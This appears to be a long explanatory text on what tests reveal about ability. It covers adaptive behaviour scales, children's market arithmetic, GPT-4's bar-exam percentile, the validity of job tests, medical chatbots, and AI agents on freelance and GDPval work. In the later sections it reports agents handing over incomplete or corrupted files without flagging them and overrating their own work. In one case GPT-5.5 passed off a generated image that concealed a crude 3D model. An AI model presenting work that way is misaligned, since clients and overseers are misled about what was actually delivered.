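In the interview version, the assessor asks open questions instead of reading out the items. She might ask a father how his son gets ready in the morning, then ask about details she still needs, such as who does up the buttons. A parent who hasn't heard the items finds it harder to steer the answers towards a high or low score. For each item, the assessor gives 2 points if the person usually does it without help or reminders, 1 if he does it sometimes or partly, and 0 if he never does it. She starts with items that suit the person's age and stops after several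 in a row that he never does. She then uses tables to convert the points into standard scores, which have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 among people of the same age.

A school exam or an IQ test is meant to measure the best a person can do, whereas an adaptive behaviour scale measures what the person usually does. Suppose a ten-year-old can make a sandwich when asked, but her father always makes it for her. She would pass a sandwich test but score 0 for that item on the scale. This makes sense for a diagnosis, because the assessor needs to know how much support she relies on. But a 0 is weak evidence that she lacks the ability, while a 2 would be much stronger evidence that she has it, because it would mean she makes the sandwich week after week without anybody setting it as a task.

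Ratings of adaptive behaviour depend on the informant, who may be biased. A parent may be proud or worried about losing services, and a teacher sees the child only at school. Alexander combined many studies and estimated the correlation between adaptive behaviour and IQ at 0.49 when parents or carers answered, 0.42 when teachers did and 0.44 when people described themselves. In the few samples where an assessor tested adaptive skills directly, it was 0.60. These figures don't show who was right, and the margins of error are wide, especially for self-reports. Direct assessment may correlate more strongly with IQ simply because both are tests. Assessors can reduce informant bias by interviewing two people who see the person in different places.

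Another objection is that the scales are norm-referenced. A standard score of 70 means two standard deviations below the average for the person's age, and in a normal distribution about 2 per cent of people would score that low even if all of them could live independently. But the answers to individual items remain on file and can be read as a criterion-referenced record, so an assessor can look up whether a man cooks his own meals and takes the bus alone, whatever his percentile. The developers also have a reason to keep easy items, because they need to tell people apart at the lower end. As a result, the scales have a ceiling effect among people of average ability, who do nearly everything on the list.

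### How closely IQ and everyday functioning agree

Alexander's analysis covered 148 samples with 16,468 people. The average correlation between IQ and adaptive behaviour was 0.46, and it rose to 0.51 after corrections for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow or wide range of IQ scores. Squaring 0.51 gives 0.26, so the two measures share about a quarter of their variance. If both have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best prediction of a person's adaptive score from their IQ is

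predicted adaptive score = 100 + r × (IQ − 100)

where r is the correlation. For an IQ of 70 and a correlation of 0.51 the prediction is about 85, which is below average but well above the usual cut-off of 70. Out of 10,000 people, about 228 have an IQ of 70 or below. The next table gives the number of them who would also have an adaptive score of 70 or below, according to Alexander's calculations for normally distributed scores.

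| Correlation | Predicted adaptive score at IQ 70 | People per 10,000 with both scores at 70 or below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.35 | 89.5 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 85 | 41 |
| 0.65 | 80.5 | 64 |
| 0.80 | 76 | 98 |
| 1 | 70 | 228 |

If IQ and adaptive scores correlate at 0.50, fewer than one in five people with a low IQ score would also have a comparably low adaptive score. A clinician who relied on IQ alone would therefore diagnose many people who do not meet the second requirement, low everyday functioning. Most of them would still find daily life somewhat harder than average, since a low IQ score predicts a lower adaptive score.

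The figure of 0.51 is an average of very different results. The correlation varies with the scale used. The estimate was 0.75 for an older instrument, the Adaptive Behavior Scale, but only 0.25 for the Adaptive Behavior Inventory for Children, which has less content on thinking and language. The correlation also varies with the IQs of the people in the sample. It was 0.75 among people with IQs in the 40s and 0.35 among those with IQs between 100 and 109. In data from 139 children who had taken both a Wechsler intelligence test and the Vineland, adaptive scores rose with IQ from about 50 to about 100 and then levelled off.

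The ceiling effect probably explains part of the weak correlation between IQ and everyday skills. Nearly everyone with an average IQ can dress, shop and hold a conversation, so scores on these items hardly vary. As with the general factor of intelligence, the weak correlation does not mean that dressing and shopping need no intelligence.

### A boy who said almost nothing

The way an assessor asks can also hide an ability. In *The Logic of Nonstandard English* (1969), the linguist William Labov disputed some educational psychologists' belief that poor black children started school with hardly any language. Their evidence included interviews in which the children barely spoke. Labov described one from a New York school. A large, friendly white man puts a toy in front of a black boy and asks him to say everything he can about it. The boy answers in a few words, with silences of up to 20 seconds.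 Labov thought the boy had good reason to keep quiet, because he was alone with an adult who had power over him and anything he said could count against him.

Labov's colleague Clarence Robins, a black man who had grown up in Harlem, did little better when he interviewed an eight-year-old called Leon. Next time, Robins brought crisps and Leon's best friend, sat on the floor with the boys, and raised topics that adults usually avoid. Leon talked freely, and the two friends competed to speak.

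Robins changed several things at once, so nobody can say which mattered most, and one boy's case can't show how often interviews mislead. Leon's lively talk with a friend also doesn't show that he could follow a school textbook. But it does rule out the explanation that he was silent earlier because he had little language to use. Robins had to change the situation to find that out, since more questions of the same kind would probably have produced more one-word answers.

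### Arithmetic at a market stall

Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, measured a difference of this kind in Recife, in north-eastern Brazil, where many children helped their parents sell goods in the street. The researchers studied five of these children, four boys and a girl aged 9 to 15, with one to eight years of schooling. An interviewer first approached each child as a customer, asked what various purchases would cost, and sometimes bought the goods. Within a week, the same interviewer gave the child a formal test with paper and pencil, using numbers and operations from the child's own sales. Some questions were word problems and others were plain arithmetic.

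| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Sales at the stall | 98.2% |
| Word problems | 73.7% |
| Sums without a context | 36.8% |

One of the boys, aged 12, sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. When a customer asked for four, he started from the price of three, 105, and added another 35 to reach 140. In the formal test he worked out 35 × 4 on paper by the school method. He multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20 and carried the 2, but he added it to the 3 before multiplying instead of after, and wrote down 200. That is more than the price of five coconuts, 175. He would probably not have made this mistake at the stall, where he was working with coconuts and prices rather than following a rule for moving digits.

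The children always did the sales before the formal test, so practice should have helped them on the test. This makes the fall in their scores more striking. But only five children were asked the 162 questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to how other children would do. The children might also have done better in the sales because they knew common prices by heart or tried harder when money was at stake.

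Forty years later, a much larger study by Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, tested these explanations with 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Researchers posing as customers asked for unusual quantities, whose prices a child was unlikely to have memorised. One might buy 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out prices of 16 and 21 rupees, add them to get 37, and give 163 in change.

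In a first group of 201 children in Kolkata, at least 95 per cent got each purchase right by their second try, but only 32 per cent could do a written division of the kind taught in the fourth year of school. Only 3 per cent solved a similar division read aloud to them, so writing was not the main obstacle. In Delhi, the researchers compared 400 market children with 200 schoolchildren of similar age, almost none of whom had ever handled a sale. The schoolchildren sold goods to the researcher in a pretend market.

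| Task in Delhi | Market children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales (real for market children, pretend for schoolchildren) | 96%, 99% and 97% | 63%, 51% and 69% |
| Imaginary sales described by the researcher, average | 76% | 96% |
| Written subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |

The figures for real and imaginary sales include answers that the children corrected on a second try. Only one of the market children in Delhi used a calculator, and 2 per cent had help from someone at the stall. Banerjee and colleagues also randomly assigned some children to be paid for correct answers and others to receive a fixed sum, which made no detectable difference. They found the same gap as the Brazilian study in a far larger sample, and ruled out help and higher stakes as the main reasons for it.

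They also confirmed that ability at a stall may not transfer. In Delhi, 96 per cent of market children could price an imaginary sale of their own goods at the usual price, and 88 per cent could do so at a new price. Only 69 per cent succeeded with two different goods, and 61 per cent when the goods were also priced in an unfamiliar way, such as by the piece instead of by weight. The children had therefore learned more than a list of prices, but they did worse as the problems became less like their daily work, and their skill helped them little with school division. The schoolchildren had the opposite difficulty. Just 1 per cent of those without market experience solved one applied problem, compared with more than a third of the working children.

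The two groups differed in other ways too. The schoolchildren in Delhi had on average completed one more year of school, and families may have chosen quicker children to serve at a stall. *Candy Selling and Math Learning* (Saxe, 1988), an earlier study of child candy sellers, described some transfer in both directions. Sellers used their street methods on school problems, and those with schooling used some school mathematics in their selling. How much children transfer evidently varies with the children and the task. A teacher can't assume from either study that a child who works out change quickly will manage long division.

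The test results did not show that the Recife vendors, who failed the written sums, lacked arithmetic, or that Leon, who stayed silent, lacked speech. A low score could mean, among other things, that the person lacks the ability or that the test did not bring it out, and more questions in the same format may not settle which. A success is easier to interpret if the observer has ruled out help and memorised answers. A girl who prices an unusual order correctly under those conditions can do the arithmetic in that setting, however she does in an exam.

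The market studies also show that observing everyday activity is a workable alternative to testing. The researchers in India made three purchases from most of the market children, used quantities the children were unlikely to have met before, and counted right and wrong answers, so the results are as easy to compare as exam marks. Conditions still differed between the groups, because the schoolchildren had pen and paper and no time limit in the pretend market. Matching such conditions matters as much when comparing people with machines. Observers can also see only the abilities a situation calls for. Buying onions from a child shows whether she can work out the price, but not whether she can read a bus timetable.

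## GPT-4 and the bar exam: what an exam score predicts

In March 2023 OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". Law graduates in many American states have to pass this exam before they may practise. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), an announcement by one tester's university, claimed on the basis of the result that an AI program could perform complex legal tasks as well as people or better. That conclusion follows only if the exam score predicts how well the candidate will do legal work. Psychologists have studied such predictions for decades, but their evidence comes from human candidates.

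### How Martínez recalculated the percentile

The Uniform Bar Exam is scored out of 400, with half the points for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for six essays and two longer written tasks. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 298 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 213. GPT-4's results on other tests varied widely. It scored at about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of a graduate admissions test, between the 8th and 22nd on a school exam in English literature, and below the 5th in competitive programming. OpenAI also described the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

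In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to identify the test takers OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez found the closest match in a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. On the July chart for the same state, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

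July candidates include people retaking the exam too, so Martínez estimated how first-time candidates score. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution and took the average, 287.6, from official data. For the standard deviation he used the formula

standard deviation = (pass mark − average) / z

where z is the point on the standard normal curve below which the share of failing candidates lies. He took the pass mark and pass rate from New York, which has the most candidates. His published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, at about the 62nd percentile.

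He next removed everyone below 270, to compare GPT-4 with people who could become lawyers. About 31 per cent of first-time candidates score below 270 and about 62 per cent score below 298. Among the 69 per cent who pass, GPT-4 therefore beats 31 in every 69, or 45 per cent. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which in his own table belongs to a score of 300.)

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
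|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. On the written half, which resembles a lawyer's work more closely than the multiple-choice questions do, GPT-4 did worse than most people who passed. Even that result may be too high, because the testers marked the essays themselves, without the official marking guide or bar examiners' training, by comparing them with good answers published by the state of Maryland. If they gave nine points too many, GPT-4's essays would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time candidates. The claim that GPT-4 passed is more certain, since its score was 28 points above the pass mark.

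Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part and got almost exactly the testers' result, with about 76 per cent of answers correct. But GPT-4's score depended on the prompt. It got 70.9 per cent right when simply asked to answer the question (the 64th percentile among first-time candidates) and 79.5 per cent when given tailored instructions and worked examples (the 87th percentile).

These figures are out of date, because GPT-4 is more than three years old and newer models have overtaken it. Bean, Payne and colleagues write in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that language models now achieve nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. When a system answers almost every question correctly, its exact percentile matters much less than whether such a score means it can do the job.

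### Validity coefficients and missing candidates

Psychologists measure criterion validity by comparing test scores with the outcome they are meant to predict, the criterion. For a job, the criterion is often a supervisor's rating some months later. The validity coefficient is the correlation between the two:

r = covariance of score and outcome / (standard deviation of scores × standard deviation of outcomes)

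The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the test score and the outcome have no linear relationship. If r is 0.5, people who score one standard deviation above average on the test will, on average, be half a standard deviation above average in job performance.

An employer usually cannot observe the outcome for everyone who took the test, because rejected applicants never do the job. The people hired have a narrower range of scores than the applicants did, and this lowers the correlation. Psychologists call the problem range restriction. Suppose a test correlates at 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and the employer hires those with the highest scores. If u is the standard deviation of scores among the people hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants, the correlation among the people hired is

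r × u / √(1 + (u² − 1) × r²)

*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives u as 0.60 when the employer hires the top half. The numerator is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the square root is about 0.92, and the correlation drops to 0.33.

| Whom the employer hires | u | Correlation among those hired |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 0.50 |
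| Top half | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Only people with one particular score | 0 | Cannot be calculated |

The test is equally good in every row. In the last row, everyone hired has the same score, so the score can't explain why some of them work better than others. Someone who studied only these employees couldn't tell whether the test predicts anything.

### How well do ability tests predict job performance?

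Psychologists can reverse this formula to estimate the correlation among all applicants, but they disagree about when they should. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of research on hiring methods. It reported a validity of 0.51 for tests of general mental ability, which made them one of the best predictors available. Thousands of later works cited it.

Sackett and colleagues reduced the estimate to 0.31, arguing that earlier analysts had taken a large correction for range restriction from one kind of study and applied it to all of them. In that kind of study, an employer tests applicants, hires some of them based on their scores, and later rates their work. Hiring by test score can severely restrict the range of scores among the people rated. But in about 80 per cent of studies, researchers test people who already have the job and got it some other way, such as through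 an interview. Their scores are spread almost as widely as those of applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if the interview and the test correlate at 0.5 or less, the standard deviation of employees' test scores is at least 90 per cent of that of applicants, unless the employer was extremely selective.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected that restriction can matter among existing employees too. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, accepted that it can, but only if the original hiring method correlated with the test at more than 0.7 and the employer hired at most one applicant in ten. They doubted that the average study met those conditions. They also pointed out that the data behind the 0.51 came from studies at least 50 years old.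 A newer analysis of 113 studies from this century put the validity at 0.23, perhaps because fewer people now work in manufacturing and more of them work in teams.

In 1973 the psychologist David McClelland argued that intelligence tests and school grades are poor predictors of success at work, and that some of their apparent predictive power reflects social background. He recommended testing people on samples of the job itself, as in a driving test. Gerald Barrett and Robert Depinet replied in 1991 that the evidence did not support him, since ability tests did predict job performance and nobody had shown that tests of competence did better.

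The newer figures partly support both sides. A validity of 0.23 or 0.31 is well above zero, so McClelland went too far if he meant that ability tests are useless. But Sackett and colleagues find that the best predictors are now measures tied to a particular job, such as structured interviews, tests of job knowledge and samples of work. Structured interviews rank first, with an average validity of 0.42, although validity ranges from roughly 0.18 to 0.66 across settings.

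### An ability that never varies

All these coefficients were calculated from people's results. Suppose that handling a legal case well requires knowing the law, which the exam measures, and remembering on Friday what the client said on Monday. The exam does not measure this second ability, a shared competence, because each question contains all the facts of the case. Suppose also that four lawyers and two AI systems take the exam and then handle 100 cases each.

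| | Exam score | Remembers the client's account | Cases handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 60 | Yes | 60 |
| George | 70 | Yes | 70 |
| Hana | 80 | Yes | 80 |
| Ivan | 90 | Yes | 90 |
| System A | 70 | No | 0 |
| System B | 95 | No | 0 |

Among the lawyers, the exam has a validity of 1, far higher than that of any real test. A regulator who relied on the lawyers' results would expect System B to handle 95 cases well, but it handles none. System B scored 25 points more than System A on the exam and does no better at the work, because neither system can remember the client's account. The exam does not predict how well systems with that limitation will handle cases.

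The rule behind the table is

cases handled well = c × k

where k is the exam score and c is 1 for a candidate who remembers and 0 for one who does not. A researcher who knew only the lawyers might propose a simpler rule, that cases handled well = k. Both rules fit all four lawyers perfectly. They would fit four million lawyers equally well, because c is 1 for every one of them and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. To estimate the effect of c, the researcher would have to divide by its variance, which is zero. A coefficient estimated where a quantity never varies carries no information about that quantity.

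This is an extreme case of range restriction. An employer who hires only high scorers can correct the correlation coefficient using the spread of scores among all applicants. That correction doesn't work for a competence nearly everyone shares, because the applicants barely vary in it either. Few people with severe amnesia take the bar exam, so the variation they would add is missing.

The example is invented, but the limitation is plausible. OpenAI said that GPT-4 had a limited context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) and "does not learn from experience". Many later products add software that stores notes from earlier conversations, so whether an AI system remembers a client may depend on that software as well as on the model.

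The argument depends on the job requiring both abilities from the same candidate. If a secretary gave System B a full summary of the case each morning, c would no longer matter and the exam would predict its results again. Many legal tasks, such as explaining a statute, may need no memory of the client. A high exam score is therefore evidence of how an AI system will perform on tasks that require the same abilities as the exam, but someone has to check which tasks those are.

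Researchers could also measure validity among AI systems directly, by having many of them take the exam and do the job. They might well find a positive correlation, since developers often improve several abilities at once. But without evidence of measurement invariance, they cannot assume that the correlation for people applies to AI systems. Jeremy Roschelle, a learning scientist, argues in Communications of the ACM that test developers check a test's predictions against people's results, so nothing guarantees that the predictions will hold for an AI system.

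Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, gives a further reason why a correlation among people may not hold for language models. Vocabulary predicts other abilities in people partly because people who learn easily pick up more words. A language model's developers determine its vocabulary, so its size doesn't indicate how easily the model learns. Similarly, a model's training data may include many old exam questions, and a score based on memory loses its usual connection with reasoning. Roitblat concludes that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines. Given his argument, nobody can take their validity for granted, but researchers would have to measure whether it is zero.

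### Chatbots that could name the illness

Bean and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford, compared how well chatbots handle medical problems on their own and when working with members of the public. Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of someone falling ill in everyday life, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, without seeing those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

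The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person read one or two of the descriptions as if they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the chatbots.

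| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose a course of action about as well as people with one, and they were better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, well below their rate when they had the full description, partly because people left things out. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots also suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and people were poor at picking the right ones. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage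 in very similar words, a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then tested whether exam questions would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams on the same conditions, and the chatbots mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60 per cent. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports that chatbots sometimes scored above 80 per cent when fewer than 20 per cent of the people using them succeeded. Across models and illnesses, exam scores and users' success rates were largely uncorrelated. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did not predict the results much better. They named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results for the different illnesses were unrelated to those of the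 human participants.

The study resembles the example of the forgetful system in one respect. A licensing question supplies the relevant symptoms, so it does not test whether the candidate would have asked for them. Noticing that a speaker has left something out and asking about it is at least partly a shared ability. A doctor who passes the exam has been holding conversations since childhood, and has also practised interviewing patients.

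But the study does not show that the chatbots lacked this ability altogether, because users also made mistakes. The researchers did not have doctors talk to the participants through the same chat window, and doctors might have lost some information too. The participants were not really ill, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether this would help the people who use them.

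*MentalHospital* (2026) reports broadly similar results from a more recent comparison of 12 language models with 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. On objective measures of clinical skill, the strongest of the specialised medical models scored on average 27 percentage points below the trainees and 37 below the experts. The experts were also rated higher for professional interviewing, at 4.25 against 3.72 for the best model. The best models matched or outperformed the experts on diagnostic rigour, choice of treatment and expressed empathy. However, Bean and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about how well these simulated patients represent real ones.

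### Should AI systems take licensing exams?

Despite these problems, Ackerman's chapter *Abilities and skills*, in the same OECD volume as Davis's, recommends licensing exams as a basis for comparing people and AI. He thinks intelligence tests are the wrong tool, because a puzzle test doesn't show whether someone can cut hair or wire a house. During the First World War, the American army used trade tests to find men who could already work as cooks, mechanics or electricians, and the most successful versions made them demonstrate the work. Ackerman suggests that the OECD look for jobs that require such tests today, group those jobs by the skills they demand, and choose a representative set. He prefers exams that combine questions with a practical part. To become a barber in New York, for example, a candidate has to know the rules and also taper the hair at the nape and trim the sideburns.

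In the example above, a written exam measures k, the candidate's knowledge. A practical exam comes closer to measuring c × k, because a candidate who lacks a necessary ability will fail the task however much they know. For example, a machine that could not tell hair from an ear would fail the barber's practical exam. Using practical tests, as Ackerman prefers, therefore answers much of the objection. The bar exam is entirely written, so it is a weak basis for comparison.

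Even a practical exam covers only what happens in the exam room. A barber's examiner has little reason to check what the candidate does when a child suddenly turns round, or whether they will recognise a regular customer next month. Ackerman writes that there is no suitable catalogue of the skills nearly all adults have, from walking and eating to using a screwdriver, and that a comparison has to take these skills into account. He also warns that licensing exams separate candidates best near the pass mark, so they would need redesigning to show how far an expert, or a machine, exceeds it.

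Another problem with his choice of jobs is that a survey of licensed jobs would leave out many of the jobs that depend most on shared competences, much as test developers leave out questions that everyone answers correctly. Ackerman observes that sorting mail or clearing restaurant tables may be especially hard for machines, though people learn such work quickly because they already have so many basic skills. Authorities seldom require a licence for it because almost anyone can do it. Researchers can avoid relying on licences by giving AI systems paid work and checking whether a client would accept the result.

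## AI systems given whole freelance projects

Researchers who give an AI system a real job can observe its work directly, so they do not need to show that an exam predicts it. A real job also requires abilities that all people share and that nobody would put in an exam. A person who designs a leaflet, for example, has to understand what the client wants, notice if a photograph is missing, and open the finished file to check that it looks right.

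### Jobs that freelancers had already done

In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, published a test made up of 240 freelance projects. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues report recruiting 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and buying samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added a few dozen projects from other sources. The projects include product models, building plans, music, animation and data analysis.

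Each project consists of the client's brief, any files needed for the job, and the work the professional delivered. The professionals reported an average of 28.9 hours and $633 per project. A few large jobs raise these averages; the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

The researchers gave the brief and files to AI agents, which are AI models that can use a computer and work through many steps unsupervised, with instructions that included "Do not ask any questions." Three trained evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers had first tried detailed marking schemes, but some work met the listed requirements and still fell short of professional standards. Individual evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time and needed about 11 minutes per comparison, since many faults were obvious.

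The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The more recent rates in this table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| System | When published | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
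| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and the newsletter Import AI (2026) give 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

Better models probably account for much of the rise, but the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and number of attempts during a test, also changed. In 2025 many agents had an hour per project by default, and the average attempt cost $2.34. The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded that the first results probably understated what the models could do,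 but added that Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4 per cent after the developers had improved the harness.

The Center for AI Safety did not find that longer projects failed more often. One might expect that pattern if the main problem were errors that accumulate over many steps. Current models could produce in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

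### Faults that an untrained person would see

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the comments from roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 systems into four types of fault. The table's last column is an interpretation in terms of shared competence and is not theirs.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Example | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes | Mostly expertise |
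| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes | Noticing that the job is unfinished |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | An empty file | Noticing that the file is broken |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house whose appearance changes between views | Noticing the change, or the expertise to prevent it |

One way to sort the faults is by whether an adult with no training in the trade would notice them. Someone who has never edited a video can tell that an 8-second video is not 8 minutes long. The same person would probably not object to how a ring holds its stone, which the Center for AI Safety criticised in a ring that Fable 5 designed. By this test, missing parts and broken files suggest a gap in shared competence, while a badly designed ring suggests a gap in expertise.

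The percentages add up to more than 100 because one piece of work can have several faults. The share with missing parts, a corrupted file or both is therefore between 35.7 and 53.3 per cent. Faults that an untrained client would see were evidently common in 2025, but the table doesn't show how common they are in newer systems' work.

The reason an agent handed over faulty work is harder to establish. An untrained adult could see that the house had changed between pictures but could not draw it consistently from four angles. An agent that delivers the inconsistent pictures may not have looked at them, may have looked and missed the difference, or may have noticed it and been unable to correct it. The harness can also cause the failure. If the only video tool makes short clips, an agent may have no easy way to produce eight minutes of film. But a human freelancer with the same tool would normally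 tell the client that most of the video was missing.

The Center for AI Safety reports that agents tend to overrate their own work and rarely examine it critically. Its newer harness therefore includes a separate critic agent, which opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back for revision. Adding the critic improved the results, which suggests that some faults had survived because no agent had looked for them.

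An agent can miss other faults even when it does look. The Center built an automated judge, an agent whose only task was to inspect finished work as a client would. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas the human evaluators accepted 6.3 per cent. In one project GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in three dimensions and deliver a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the model itself was crude and misshapen. To discover this, the judge had to examine the model in the right software. Many adults could not do that either, so even noticing a fault sometimes takes expertise.

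### When the task comes with everything needed

OpenAI published a different test of work, *GDPval*, in September 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The 1,320 tasks cover 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy, including law, nursing and property sales. Each takes an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI uses 220 of them for its main results.

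Other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's and picked the better one or called a tie. They weren't told which was which, but the style sometimes made it clear, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. In the first round, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons. The best result had risen to about 74 per cent by the time of Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 poster on *GDPval*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

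Because ties count in the AI's favour, the result for two equally good workers would be somewhat above 50 per cent. If a share t of comparisons are ties, each worker wins half of the rest, so each wins or ties in

t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

of them. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent and tied 14 per cent. With that many ties, an equally good human expert would score 57 per cent, so GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 per cent was well above parity on these tasks.

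But the tasks leave out the work of finding the right information. In one, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to write instructions for colleagues who book guest accommodation, using a document that lists the steps and another with the screenshots. At a real club, the concierge would first have to find out how bookings work, perhaps by asking whoever handles them, and might notice that a colleague's notes describe an old system. People do this without being told to, but a task that supplies the right documents does not test whether an AI system would.

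Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this with prompts that averaged 42 per cent of the original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. Professionals did not work from the short prompts, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop was specific to the AI.

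AI systems score much higher on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index, and the kind of work is a likelier reason than the completeness of the instructions, which were complete in both. Most GDPval tasks end in a document or spreadsheet, while most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require pictures, sound or 3D models, which current AI systems handle less well than text.

OpenAI also tried to reduce careless mistakes. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced had contained stray black squares. The researchers added instructions to convert finished documents to images and look at them, and the share of cases in which agents did so rose from 15 to 97 per cent. GPT-5 could evidently inspect a document but usually didn't unless told to. The black squares disappeared, but the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86 to 64 per cent, so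 inspection was not always enough.

Counting losses overstates how often an ability was missing, because work that loses a comparison can still be usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29 per cent as bad or catastrophic, including about 3 per cent as catastrophic. In another 23 per cent, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the AI's version. The rest, nearly half, were acceptable but weaker than the human's.

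### Six days to answer a research question

AI developers have an interest in how their models' results look, so tests by outside researchers are valuable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was prepared for. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

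Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and further credit for experiments. It could search the web, rent computers and send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. One paper scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents rejected these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and then wrote papers about what had not worked. Most adults don't have the expertise to know how much evidence a good paper needs.

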